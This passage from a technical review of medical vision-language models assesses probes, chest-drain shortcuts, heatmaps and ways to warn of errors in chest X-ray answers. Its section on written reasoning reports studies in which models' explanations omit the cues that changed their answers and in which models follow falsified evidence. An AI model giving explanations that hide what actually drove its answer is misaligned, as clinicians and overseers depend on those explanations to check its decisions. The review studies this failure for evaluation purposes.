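The failure is less specific to pneumothorax than the audit suggests. Qwen2.5-VL also missed all 432 effusions, and HuatuoGPT-Vision missed all but three. The correct answer to half the questions was "Yes", but Qwen2.5-VL answered "Yes" to only 8.9% and HuatuoGPT-Vision to 14.7%. Kale and Bajwa point out that a prompt requiring a one-word answer raised HuatuoGPT-Vision's detection rate to 79.2% for nodules but only 6.2% for pneumothorax. However, the model's false alarms for nodules rose by about as much, so it was answering "Yes" more often without getting better at detecting nodules.

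The audit also includes a grounding score for how much the answers depend on the image:

$$\text{grounding} = P(\text{answer changes} \mid \text{swap}) - P(\text{answer changes} \mid \text{mild edit})$$

The swap replaces a positive film with another patient's film that lacks the finding. The mild edit rotates the original by up to two degrees, changes its brightness by up to 5% and compresses it slightly. Lingshu scored 0.457, MedGemma 0.418, HuatuoGPT-Vision 0.091 and Qwen2.5-VL 0.075.

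These scores show that Lingshu and MedGemma respond more to the image, but not that they respond to the disease. A model that gave each patient a random but fixed answer, "Yes" for half and "No" for the rest, would change half its answers after a swap and almost none after a mild edit. It would score about 0.5, higher than any of these four scores. Lotfinia and colleagues' swap premium avoids this problem because its control is another patient's film with the same label, so the random model would score zero.

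### Is the finding suppressed at the output?

Kale and Bajwa trained linear probes at the last prompt token and concluded that, in the two failing models, the finding is "represented internally but suppressed at the output". If so, developers might be able to correct the answer without improving the model's vision. The table gives the evidence. The answer margin is "Yes" minus "No", averaged over the positive ChestX-ray14 films.

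| | MedGemma-4B | Lingshu-7B | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean margin on positive films | −3.19 | +1.41 | −1.10 | −3.91 |
| AUC of the margin, ChestX-ray14 | 0.795 | 0.841 | 0.641 | 0.586 |
| AUC of the last-layer probe, ChestX-ray14 | 0.819 | 0.786 | 0.613 | 0.545 |
| The same, positive films without a drain | 0.631 | 0.598 | 0.411 | 0.421 |
| AUC of the last-layer probe, SIIM-ACR | 0.891 | 0.851 | 0.746 | 0.716 |

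MedGemma's average margin is nearly as low as Qwen2.5-VL's −3.91, yet MedGemma detects 38% of the pneumothorax cases. The low average is therefore weak evidence for the researchers' interpretation that Qwen2.5-VL rejects pneumothorax firmly rather than hesitating. The two models differ much more in how well their margins rank the films, which the AUC measures.

If the models suppressed the finding at the output, a probe on the last layer should separate the films much better than the margin does. On ChestX-ray14, the probe did slightly worse than the margin in both failing models. The probe may underestimate the information in that layer because its thousands of weights are learned from only a few hundred films, but these results give no sign that information is lost between the last layer and the answer.

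The models have a problem with their cut-off, as Kale and Bajwa note. Qwen2.5-VL's margins are slightly higher on positive films than on negative ones, but all are below zero, so it always answers "No". Lowering the cut-off would produce some "Yes" answers, but many would be wrong. If the margins for positive and negative films follow bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off at an AUC of 0.586 gives a balanced accuracy of about 56%.

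The researchers also probed every layer. The finding was easiest to read in the later layers of Lingshu (around layer 27) and MedGemma (layers 19 to 24). In Qwen2.5-VL, the AUC peaked at 0.634 in layer 1 and then declined, which the researchers interpret as a signal that fades before it reaches the output.

That peak is partly an effect of choosing the layer after seeing the results. Every layer's AUC includes some chance error, so the highest of 28 is probably too high. Kale and Bajwa corrected for this by choosing the layer using only the patients in the fitting groups and then testing it on the held-out patients. Qwen2.5-VL's best AUC then fell to 0.578, which is inside the 95% interval for the last layer (0.507 to 0.583), so the evidence that the signal fades in this model is weak. Kale and Bajwa were right to base their main comparison on the last layer of every model.

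Chest drains are another problem in ChestX-ray14 because a probe may detect the tube instead of the air. On the 92 positive films without a visible drain, the probe's AUC fell for every model. It fell below 0.5 for the two failing models, so their probes tended to rank these positive films below the negative ones. The exact values are uncertain because the sample is small and a model supplied the drain labels, but they provide no evidence of a readable pneumothorax.

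The researchers also removed the direction in the hidden states that best indicated a drain, which changed the AUC by at most 0.067. They treat this as reassuring, but Qwen2.5-VL's AUC was originally only 0.045 above chance, so a change of that size could remove its entire signal. Removing one direction may also leave information about the drain in other directions.

Kale and Bajwa's strongest evidence comes from SIIM-ACR, where the failing models' probes reached AUCs of 0.716 and 0.746. A radiologist had outlined the air on each positive film, so a drain had not already removed all of it. However, a film can show both a pneumothorax and a drain, and Kale and Bajwa did not repeat the drain-free test on this dataset. They also did not report the margin's AUC there. If it was also about 0.7, the output would carry roughly the same information as the last layer, and only the cut-off would be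 wrong.

The results fit a simpler explanation, that the two models have a weak internal trace of pneumothorax and a strong tendency to answer "No". If so, correcting the output alone would help only a little. By the same bell-curve calculation, an AUC of 0.716 allows a balanced accuracy of about 66%, while Lingshu already achieves 80.6% on SIIM-ACR. Lingshu starts from the same base model as HuatuoGPT-Vision, so the architecture doesn't prevent a stronger trace. The probes read only the last token, so the rest of the information may still be present at the image tokens.

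### Shortcuts inside a medical image encoder

The drain problem raises the question of where in a model such a shortcut forms. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that shortcuts are well documented in models' behaviour but that their mechanism remains unexplained.

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of shortcuts layer by layer. They froze MedCLIP's image encoder, attached a linear probe to each of its 16 building blocks and another to its final output, and trained all 17 probes to predict disease. At each depth they measured confidence, defined as the distance between the predicted probability and 0.5. They followed an earlier experiment by Boland and colleagues on artificially biased images, in which noise spread over the whole image affected confidence in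 early layers and a small red square affected it in later ones. Pedersen and colleagues expected scanner differences to affect early layers, like the noise, and drains to affect later layers, like the square.

For pneumothorax in ChestX-ray14, confidence stayed low until block 13. It then rose to 0.35–0.41 on positive films but stayed below 0.25 on negative ones. Confidence was higher on negative films with a drain than on those without one. The researchers interpreted this as evidence that the model uses drains as a shortcut for detecting pneumothorax, and that this shortcut forms late in the network.

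The pattern has other possible explanations. Confidence rose on positive films both with and without drains, as it would if the encoder recognises a collapsed lung only in its later blocks. The measure also doesn't distinguish "yes" from "no", so higher confidence on a negative film with a drain could mean a firmer "no" rather than a mistaken "yes". A probe trained to predict the drain itself at each block would be a more direct test. The final probe's AUC was 0.840 on films with drains and 0.812 on films without. This gap is much smaller than the one Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found in an older network, where the AUCs were 0.940 and 0.770.

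The drain labels are also poor. For films without a pneumothorax, they came from an automatic classifier, which labeled 46% of those in the test set as having a drain. The researchers looked at five images and found a drain in three that the classifier had labeled as having none.

The evidence on scanners is weaker still. In PadChest, confidence in pneumothorax rose early, at block 3, as Pedersen and colleagues had predicted for a scanner shortcut. But one of the two scanners contributed only four positive test films, and its images also have a letter "R" in the corner. They acknowledge that they can't tell which kind of shortcut they observed. For an enlarged heart, which had many positive films, the curves for the two scanners were about the same.

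Sex and age could act as shortcuts in the same way. Pedersen and colleagues found no notable difference in AUC between female and male patients in ChestX-ray14, and Kale and Bajwa found no disparity by sex or age after correcting for multiple comparisons. Neither team trained a probe to predict these attributes. Equal accuracy doesn't rule out a shortcut, because a model can represent a patient's sex, and even use it, while making errors equally often in both groups.

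### Where does the information get lost?

Kale and Bajwa probed only the language model. Zhu and colleagues probed every layer of the vision encoder, connector and language model in 14 medical models. Their three classification tasks were to label breast ultrasounds as normal, benign or malignant (780 images), identify COVID-19 on CT (746 images taken from preprints), and identify pneumonia on chest X-rays of children aged one to five (5,856 images). They repeated the probing after fine-tuning each model on each task, which gave a total of 84 curves of probe accuracy against depth.

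Their probes were small two-layer networks rather than linear classifiers. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, while a two-layer network can also respond to combinations, such as one number being high while another is low. It may therefore find information that a linear probe misses. But because it does more computation, its success is weaker evidence that the model's next layer can easily use that information. Comparing both kinds of probe on the same hidden states helps to show how much the result depends on the probe's extra computation.

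In the vision encoder, probe accuracy on ultrasound and CT usually rose with depth and then levelled off, while on chest X-rays it sometimes fell steadily. The language models varied more. In some, probe accuracy dropped sharply at the first layer and then recovered, while in others it barely changed or declined. The final answer was usually less accurate than the last probe, but occasionally more accurate.

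Zhu and colleagues propose four ways in which models fail:

- The vision encoder doesn't capture the details that matter for the diagnosis.
- The connector loses detail when it converts the encoder's output for the language model.
- The language model doesn't interpret the image in the light of the question, because the image tokens can't draw on text that comes after them.
- The model has the information but doesn't turn it into the correct written answer.

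Zhu and colleagues describe the connector as a "lossy compression channel", yet their own curves show that accuracy barely changed across it, and they report that its influence was secondary. Both could be true if the connector loses fine detail that these three tasks don't require. Pneumonia often affects a large area of the lung, but a pneumothorax can be tiny. The study did not test a finding that small, so connector loss remains a hypothesis.

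To compare models, the researchers combined the probe accuracies in each module into a feature health score:

$$\text{FHS} = P_{\text{end}} \times \left(1 + \ln\frac{P_{\text{end}}}{\sqrt{P_{\text{start}}\,P_{\text{min}}}}\right) \times \exp\left(-0.2\,\frac{\sum_i |P_{i+1} - P_i|}{P_{\text{end}}}\right)$$

$P_{\text{start}}$, $P_{\text{min}}$ and $P_{\text{end}}$ are the accuracies at the module's first, worst and last layers. The middle factor rewards improvement, and the last factor penalises fluctuations between layers.

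The score can favour the worse module. If accuracy climbs smoothly from 70% to 80%, the score is 80 × 1.134 × 0.975, or about 88.4. If accuracy starts at 85% and stays there, the score is only 85, although more information comes out at the end. This matters when reading the averages over the 14 models:

| Dataset | Vision encoder score | Connector score | Language model score | Final accuracy (%) |
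|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 104.8 | 85.0 | 86.2 | 86.2 |
| COVID-19 CT | 90.8 | 82.0 | 77.6 | 81.4 |
| Chest X-ray | 72.3 | 75.1 | 74.9 | 75.8 |

The ultrasound score falls from 104.8 at the encoder to 85.0 at the connector, probably mostly because the encoder's score includes a bonus for improving over many layers. A connector that preserves its input can't receive this bonus, so the accuracy curves are a better guide to where information disappears.

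A separate experiment gives stronger evidence about the encoder. The researchers trained the vision encoder from MedGemma-1.5-4B on its own to classify pneumonia, and it reached 85.2% accuracy. A probe on the encoder's last layer had reached only 69.9%, and fine-tuning the full model had reached 70.0%. For ShizhenGPT-7B-VL, another medical model, training the encoder directly gave 88.3%, against 74.5% for the probe and 73.7% for the full model. The X-rays contain enough information to do better, and the encoder can learn to extract it. Much of the shortfall on this task therefore arises before the language model receives any input.

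The ultrasound results need more caution. Takeda and Sakai examined image encoders on what appears to be the same collection, in which some images have written notes or graphical marks. In every model they tested, the images clustered by these marks, and some clusters reflected the meaning of the words. If the marks are more common on images with tumours, a probe could score well by detecting the marks. Zhu and colleagues' high ultrasound accuracy may therefore overstate how well the models represent the tumours.

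### When a probe beats the model's own answers

In *MedProb*, Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026) studied 14 pairs of general and medical models. When a probe answered questions better than the model did, they took this as evidence that the model's internal states contained information missing from its answers. For each model, they trained a logistic regression at every layer to predict the correct option from the hidden state at the last input token. They used up to 1,000 training questions from each benchmark, chose the layer using separate validation questions, and compared the probe's answers with the model's own.

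The gaps were often large. On PathVQA, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about pathology images, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 58.6% of questions correctly when prompted, while its probe answered 86.2% correctly. The researchers conclude that the main bottleneck is often how users get knowledge out of a model rather than what the model represents.

Part of the gap comes from how the models answer. When prompted, Qwen3-VL-30B scored 6% on OmniMedVQA, a benchmark with four options per question, where guessing would give 25%. A score that far below chance suggests a problem with answer format rather than a lack of knowledge. To avoid such problems, the researchers also took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. Across three models and three benchmarks, this raised average accuracy from 59.8% to 64.4%, while the probes reached 78.6%.

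The probes also had an advantage over the prompted models because they had learned from labelled questions in the same benchmark. Two controls show that some of what the probes learned had nothing to do with the images. In one, the researchers retrained the probe with a black image in place of every real one, and in the other, they paired each question with the wrong image. The table gives accuracy in percent.

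| Model and method | SLAKE | VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, prompted | 69.9 | 68.1 |
| Its probe, correct images | 82.4 | 76.0 |
| Its probe, black images | 67.2 | 68.4 |
| Its probe, wrong images | 66.5 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, prompted | 76.6 | 69.6 |
| Its probe, correct images | 84.1 | 75.3 |
| Its probe, black images | 67.7 | 68.4 |
| Its probe, wrong images | 65.8 | 69.1 |

The correct images raised the probes' accuracy by 6 to 18 points, so the hidden states contain useful image information. But on VQA-RAD, a probe that never received a real image was about as accurate as the prompted model with a real image. Regularities in a benchmark's questions can therefore account for much of a probe's score. Nourbakhsh and colleagues did not run these controls on PathVQA, where the gap between probes and prompting was widest.

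Probes also transferred poorly between benchmarks. Probes trained on SLAKE or VQA-RAD had 58.6–63.0% accuracy on PathVQA across the three models tested, compared with 82–85% for probes trained on PathVQA itself. Some of the drop is expected, because PathVQA covers pathology and the others cover radiology. Still, a probe that relied on a general representation of the correct answer should have transferred better.

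The fairest comparison between a probe and a model's own answers gives both labelled examples to learn from. Nourbakhsh and colleagues fine-tuned two models on each benchmark's full training set and trained probes on up to 1,000 of the same examples. The probes still did better than the fine-tuned models' own answers on SLAKE (84.7% against 79.5%) and VQA-RAD (70.3% against 59.5%). On PathVQA, where the gap had been largest before fine-tuning, the models' answers matched the probes. Suppressed knowledge is therefore a less likely explanation for the original PathVQA gap.

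The choice between linear and nonlinear probes made little difference here. Replacing the logistic regression with a small neural network changed average accuracy from 81.3% to 80.9% for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and from 81.4% to 81.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision's best layer changed from 20 to 13 to 23 across three different samples of PathVQA questions, so a single "best layer" is poor evidence of where a model stores an answer.

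Nourbakhsh and colleagues also compared medical models with the general models they came from, but their results contradict each other. In their table of differences, the probe for MediX-R1-2B, a medical model, scores 11.3 points higher than the probe for its general counterpart, Qwen3-VL-2B. In their layer-by-layer plot, it scores far lower. The signs in the table may be reversed, so the table isn't reliable evidence of which medical models improved.

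In some cases the model scored higher when prompted than its probe did. On OmniMedVQA, MediX-R1-30B scored 76% when prompted and 65% with a probe, and MedMO-8B scored 99% and 97%. The researchers suggest that MedMO-8B's result reflects the prompt format and overlap with its training data. They also describe a case where a model correctly identified the tissue in a microscope image as lung and the probe got it wrong. The model may have used information from other layers or positions, or combined it in a way that a linear probe can't. For the same reasons, a probe's failure to detect a pneumothorax that the model missed doesn't establish on its own that the finding is absent from the model's internal states.

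## Do attention maps, heatmaps or written explanations show when an answer can be trusted?

A radiologist using a medical VLM is more likely to be given a coloured map over the X-ray, or a few sentences of reasoning before the answer, than a probe. Either could show what the answer is based on or warn that it may be wrong, but an explanation that does one may not do the other. For example, if a model detects pneumothorax from the presence of a chest drain, an accurate map marks the drain whether the answer is right or wrong.

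### How maps and explanations are made

An attention map for MedGemma 4B shows how much weight the attention heads give to each of the 256 image tokens when the model computes the first token of its answer. Researchers average the weights over the heads in a layer, arrange them in a 16 × 16 grid, and enlarge the grid to overlay it on the X-ray. A variant called attention rollout multiplies the weights of successive layers to trace information back through the network.

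A large attention weight shows that a head drew on a token, but not what the head took from it. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.6 to a token at the top of the lung and 0.1 to a token on a chest drain. With a weight of 1, the lung token's vector would add 0.1 to the "Yes" minus "No" margin, and the drain token's vector would add 3. With their actual weights, they add 0.06 and 0.3. The attention map is brightest at the top of the lung, although the drain token contributed five times as much to the margin. A token's vector may also contain information about other parts of the film.

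Gradient-based heatmaps use the effect on the answer. A gradient measures how much a score changes when one number inside the model changes very slightly. In Grad-CAM, a widely used method from 2017, the brightness at image position $i$ is

$$\text{map}_i = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A_{ik}\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\partial s}{\partial A_{ik}}$$

where $s$ is the score being explained, such as the answer margin, $A_{ik}$ is the $k$-th number in the hidden state at position $i$, and $N$ is the number of positions.

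Gradients can miss important evidence because they describe only tiny changes. If the margin stops rising once half of a large effusion is visible, a slight change to a film showing all of it has no effect, so the gradient is close to zero even though removing the whole effusion would reverse the answer. The integrated gradients method reduces this problem by adding up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

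A chain-of-thought explanation is text that the model writes before its answer. Each word becomes part of the input for the next, so the reasoning can influence the answer. But the hidden states at the end of the prompt may already strongly favour one answer, and the model can then write reasoning that fits it.

### Do heatmaps mark the evidence that the model used?

Testing a heatmap requires knowing which evidence the model used, and a radiologist's box around the disease doesn't show that. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to identify that evidence by editing the images. They asked six open models, including two versions of MedGemma, whether there was evidence of each of 6,170 findings that experts had boxed in three chest X-ray datasets.

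They then kept a model's answer only if it passed three checks:

1. The answer was correct.
2. It changed when RadEdit, an image-editing model, repainted the boxed region without the finding.
3. It stayed the same when RadEdit repainted everything outside the box, under each of two editing instructions.

Only 1,880 of the correct direct answers passed, about one in ten. This is partly because every question asked about a finding that was present, so a model inclined to say "Yes" did well without using the image. The general-purpose Gemma3-4B answered 85% of the ImaGenome questions correctly, but only 3.5% of those correct answers passed. MedGemma-4B answered 58% correctly, and 34% of those passed. The correct answers that failed were not necessarily guesses, because an answer could also fail if the edit left traces of the disease or the box did not cover all of it.

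For the answers that passed, Xiong and colleagues compared the maps from 11 existing methods with the expert boxes. The main measure was intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the map and the box divided by the total area they cover. Precision is the share of the marked area that lies inside the box, and recall is the share of the box the map marks. The table gives some of the results in percent, averaged over the models. MedFocus is the researchers' own method.

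| Method | IoU, ImaGenome | Precision, ImaGenome | Recall, ImaGenome | IoU, VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attention head | 15.9 | 48.2 | 19.1 | 6.9 |
| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 12.7 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 39.3 | 99.9 | 7.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 44.8 | 80.6 | 8.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7 | 46.4 | 13.5 | 9.4 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 13.6 |
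| MedFocus | 54.3 | 64.7 | 80.1 | 14.9 |

Gradient-weighted attention achieved the highest IoU of the existing methods on ImaGenome, but did so by marking a very broad area, about 60% of it outside the box. Such a map is of little use to a radiologist. Some of the other low scores came from the cut-off used to turn a map into boxes. Tuning the cut-off for three of the methods raised their average IoU over all the datasets from 13–20% to 25–26%, still below the 37.9% for MedFocus.

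MedFocus outlines 11 anatomical regions, such as the left lung and the heart, blacks out each region or a matching pair, and measures how far the probability of the original answer falls, without using attention or gradients. It marks the region with the largest fall, or the whole film if no region cuts the probability by more than a quarter. The regions come from ImaGenome, which may help explain why MedFocus's IoU was so much higher on that dataset. On VinDr-CXR, it barely beat occlusion, which slides a small black patch over the film. A lung is too large a region to pinpoint a nodule, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of regions limits the map's precision.

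If a drain lies inside the box, RadEdit may remove it along with the pneumothorax, and the answer may change because the drain is gone. A map would then score well for marking the right region even though the model used the drain as a shortcut. The benchmark also covers only correct answers, so it can't show whether maps help detect errors. MedFocus maps generally overlapped less with the expert boxes when the model was wrong, but this overlap can't be measured for a new patient, who has no expert box.

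### What does a good localisation score establish?

The argument for maps is reasonable. Imran, Lee and Lee (2026), in *MATEX*, hold that physicians must be able to trace a prediction to visible evidence and that developers need maps to discover hidden biases. A map can be imperfect and still help developers find biases. If the brightest area is repeatedly the lettering in the corner of the film, a developer has good reason to run a swap or occlusion test.

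MATEX attempts to make maps more precise by combining several sources:

$$A_{\text{MATEX}} = 0.5\,A_{\text{grad}} + 0.2\,A_{\text{flow}} + \lambda_c\,(C \odot A_{\text{grad}}) + 0.2\,(M \odot A_{\text{grad}})$$

$A_{\text{grad}}$ is a gradient map and $A_{\text{flow}}$ is a weighted sum of attention maps that gives later layers more weight. $C$ reduces the gradient where attention varies between layers, with a strength $\lambda_c$ that the user can set. $M$ comes from the text. If the phrase is "opacity in the left lower lung", a rule finds the location words and raises the map's values in that part of the image. $\odot$ multiplies the maps position by position.

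The text term improves the map's appearance but makes it less useful as evidence. In an example from Imran and colleagues, the raw map highlights an unrelated area, and $M$ shifts it towards the region named in the report. If the model did use the unrelated area, the correction hides a failure that a developer would want to find. The rule may also shift the map to the wrong lung. Its example places the "right apex" in the right half of the image, but a standard frontal X-ray shows the patient's right lung on the left. The rule would work only if the images or coordinates were mirrored.

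Imran and colleagues tested MATEX on MS-CXR with CLIP, a general contrastive model, so the maps explain a match score between an X-ray and a phrase. MATEX did about as well as M2IB, an earlier method. Its "confidence increase" was 47.6% against 45.9% for M2IB, and it scored 37.9% against 38.7% on a test that retrains the model after masking the highlighted areas. They also report a slightly smaller drop in confidence (0.51 against 0.55) as an advantage. But they describe this as the drop after masking the highlighted pixels, and a small drop would then mean that those pixels hardly mattered. They may have used the usual version of this measure, which keeps the highlighted pixels and removes the rest. They list localisation accuracy among their measures but give no score for it.

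Even a high localisation score would show only that the map's bright area overlaps the box an expert drew around the disease. The score can be high when the model relied on a drain inside that box, or low when it correctly relied on a sign elsewhere, such as a shifted heart. It can also be low because the box is poor, as the radiologists in Lotfinia and colleagues' study judged many MS-CXR boxes to be. Localisation scores are useful for assessing a model that outlines disease. To assess a yes-or-no answer, they should be combined with an intervention, such as an occlusion test with a control rectangle.

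### Does written reasoning reflect the decision?

Written reasoning can name a sign and its location, which a clinician can check. *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations* (Moll, Graf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such reasoning reflects the model's decision by altering the text or image of chest X-ray questions and examining what six models wrote. *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal and Mahanta, 2026) reports that the alterations included a fake radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer and a box drawn on the image. If an added cue changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention the cue.

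An automated evaluator scored the explanations for clinical fidelity, for attribution (whether they identify what influenced the answer) and for whether their tone of confidence was appropriate. Four radiologists also scored explanations. Agreement between the evaluator and the radiologists, measured by Kendall's tau-b (1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation), was 0.670 for attribution, 0.387 for fidelity and 0.091 for confidence. These values were within the range of agreement between the radiologists themselves, but some of the radiologists hardly agreed with each other about confidence, and Moll and colleagues advise caution about that score.

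Proprietary models scored 25.0% on attribution and open-source models 1.4%. The difference in fidelity was much smaller (36.1% against 31.7%), and some open-source models were as accurate as the proprietary ones. So one model's explanations can be about as clinically sound as another's, and its answers as accurate, even though its explanations almost never identify what influenced those answers. Text cues also changed the explanations more than image cues did.

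Getting models to mention the cue wouldn't be enough, because Moll and colleagues found that acknowledging a cue did not ensure grounding. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, showed the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-VL-7B 50 images of coloured polygons that it had previously described correctly. When they added a mark endorsing a wrong answer, the model chose that answer 44 times, and 40 of those explanations did not mention the mark. When they also added a misleading sentence, the model chose the wrong answer 49 times, but only six of its explanations mentioned neither cue. It therefore acknowledged a cue more often even though it made more errors. Of the 49 explanations, 35 mentioned the sentence but not the mark.

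Written reasoning may still affect the answer. Bhowal and Mahanta edited one clinical detail in a model's own reasoning, such as changing an enlarged heart to a normal one, and checked whether the answer changed to match. They tested LLaVA-Med and MedGemma-4B on 1,000 VQA-RAD questions each and based their main results on the questions with closed answers. In one version, the edited text replaced the model's own earlier words, and in the other, the prompt presented it as "Evidence".

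| Share of answers that followed the edit (%) | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Edit presented as "Evidence" | 33.3 | 55.9 |
| Edit in place of the model's own words | 73.5 | 61.6 |
| The same, edits to whether a finding is present | 86.0 | 74.3 |
| The same, edits to left or right | 17.2 | 47.4 |

Replacing the model's own reasoning with a reworded version that kept the same clinical content changed only 3.3% and 0.5% of the answers. The clinical content therefore does affect the answer. Left and right are an exception, which is worrying because confusing them can lead to treatment on the wrong side. However, the figures for left and right come from only 29 and 38 questions.

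The reasoning averaged only 11 words for LLaVA-Med and 30 for MedGemma. One LLaVA-Med trace is just the statement that the heart appears enlarged. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, that statement already contains the answer, and the model only has to be consistent to follow it.

More importantly, the edits test whether the answer depends on the text, but not whether the text depends on the image. Every answer LLaVA-Med gave in Lotfinia and colleagues' study was "Yes", which is compatible with reasoning that controls the answer but doesn't depend on the X-ray. When Bhowal and Mahanta replaced the image with a grey one, MedGemma's answers followed the edited "Evidence" 68.3% of the time, up from 55.9% with the real image. The real image must have reduced the influence of the false text, but not enough to overcome it in most cases.

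Developers can try to tie a model's reasoning more closely to the image during training. *S-Chain* (Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents 12,000 medical images on which experts linked each reasoning step to a box, and reports that training on them improved grounding and robustness. However, a model trained this way may also learn to produce convincing boxes that it doesn't use in its decision. Removing the boxed evidence and checking whether both the reasoning and the answer change would show whether the model relies on it.

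### How to score a warning of errors

A signal could be useful to a hospital without explaining anything if it is higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. Researchers usually score such signals by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used for probes, but here it compares wrong answers with correct ones instead of films with and without a disease.

For example, suppose a model answers ten questions. The three wrong answers have risk scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the seven correct ones have 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in 17 of the 21 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 17/21, or 0.81. A hospital still has to choose the score at which an answer goes to a radiologist for checking:

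| Refer answers scoring at least | Errors caught | Errors missed | Needless referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The AUROC is 0.81 in every row. The right threshold depends on the harm from a missed error, the time a referral takes, and how common errors are. The harm and referral time will differ between a pneumothorax and a healed rib fracture. The lowest threshold refers three sevenths of the correct answers. If only 30 answers in 1,000 were wrong, catching all of them would require about 416 needless referrals.

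### Attention against hidden states

In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (May 2026), Mann, Saravanan and colleagues compared attention with other warning signals in a set of tests called the VLM Reliability Probe. They tested three general-purpose models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B, but no medical models.

They first measured the shape of the attention map. Its spatial entropy is

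$$H = -\sum_s m_s \log m_s$$

where $m_s$ is the share of attention on patch $s$. It is zero if all the attention is on one patch and highest if it is spread evenly. They also counted the separate areas that received the most attention. If focused attention meant a reliable answer, both measures should have been lower for correct answers. Over 3,090 questions, their correlations with correctness were −0.012 and 0.001, and both 95% intervals included zero and stayed within 0.05 of it.

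A review of individual cases suggests why. In about 15% of 100 wrong answers from LLaVA, attention was focused on the right object, such as a chair that the model then said was absent. In about 22% of the correct answers, attention was scattered, mostly on questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy. The same problem would likely arise with chest X-rays, which also have both small and widespread findings.

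Attention still matters to the computation. Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. Mann and colleagues give no figure for masking 30% at random, so some of the loss may come from removing that much of any image. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, from a general model in simulated games. Adding a fixed amount to the model's attention on image tokens, without retraining, reproduced part of the gain in visual question answering from training. The amount of attention on the image can therefore affect accuracy even if the shape of the attention map doesn't predict it.

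The next table compares warning signals by AUROC on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph.

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the attention map | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among 10 sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Probe on the best layer's hidden state | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

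The probe was a logistic regression trained to predict whether the answer was correct. Mann and colleagues used separate validation questions to choose which layer to probe, which avoids the selection problem in some layer-by-layer results for medical models. They conclude that hidden-state probes should replace attention heatmaps for judging whether an answer can be trusted.

The evidence against relying on the shape of attention maps is stronger than the evidence for probes. A larger network, trained on the correctness labels and given LLaVA's attention maps from all 32 layers, reached an AUROC of 0.725, so attention contains some information about errors, but not in a form that a person could read from a heatmap. The paper also lists a probe on LLaVA's final hidden state with an AUROC of only 0.620. The layer the paper recommends for LLaVA is also at the very end of the network, and the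 paper doesn't explain the gap between 0.620 and 0.956.

Which signal works best also depends on the task. Across four benchmarks, the probe beat the answer's probability in seven of 12 comparisons. On VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs, PaliGemma's answer probability scored 0.892 and its probe 0.795. A hospital that chose probes because of the POPE results could therefore get the weaker signal for its own questions.

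Mann and colleagues then tested whether the neurons their probe relied on affect the answers. Here a neuron means one number in the hidden state. Disabling the five most important neurons in LLaVA lowered accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%, a loss of four correct answers out of 200, while disabling five random ones had no effect. Accuracy on object identification fell from 100% to 91.7%, also a loss of at most four answers. According to the text, disabling any single neuron has an effect of half a point or less, which contradicts the mean drop of 30.1% given in a figure caption.

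In Qwen2-VL, disabling 2,000 random neurons, 56% of the layer, raised accuracy from 55% to 57% on 100 questions. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model spreads the relevant information widely. If the questions are yes-or-no, guessing would score about 50%, so accuracy had little room to fall and the PaliGemma result is more persuasive. Disabling 1,000 neurons in that model, about half of the layer, lowered accuracy from 97% to 96%.

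### Detecting errors on medical images

The evidence so far suggests that the probability a medical model gives its answer is a poor warning of error, since the systems Lotfinia and colleagues tested also gave high probabilities to wrong answers.

Repeated sampling means asking a model the same question several times with some randomness in its choice of words. For free-text answers, researchers group the samples by meaning and calculate semantic entropy, which is zero when all the samples agree. If seven of ten answers mean "no pneumothorax" and three mean "small pneumothorax", the semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 0.61. *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025) applies a version of this method.

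Sampling can't detect an error that the model makes every time. Even on POPE, about one in 11 answers was wrong when all ten samples agreed. The failures in Kale and Bajwa's pneumothorax audit would be even harder to detect this way. Qwen2.5-VL's average margin ("Yes" minus "No") on positive films was −3.91, which corresponds to a probability of about 2% for "Yes". For a film with that margin, ten ordinary samples would all be "No" about 82% of the time, giving an entropy of zero.

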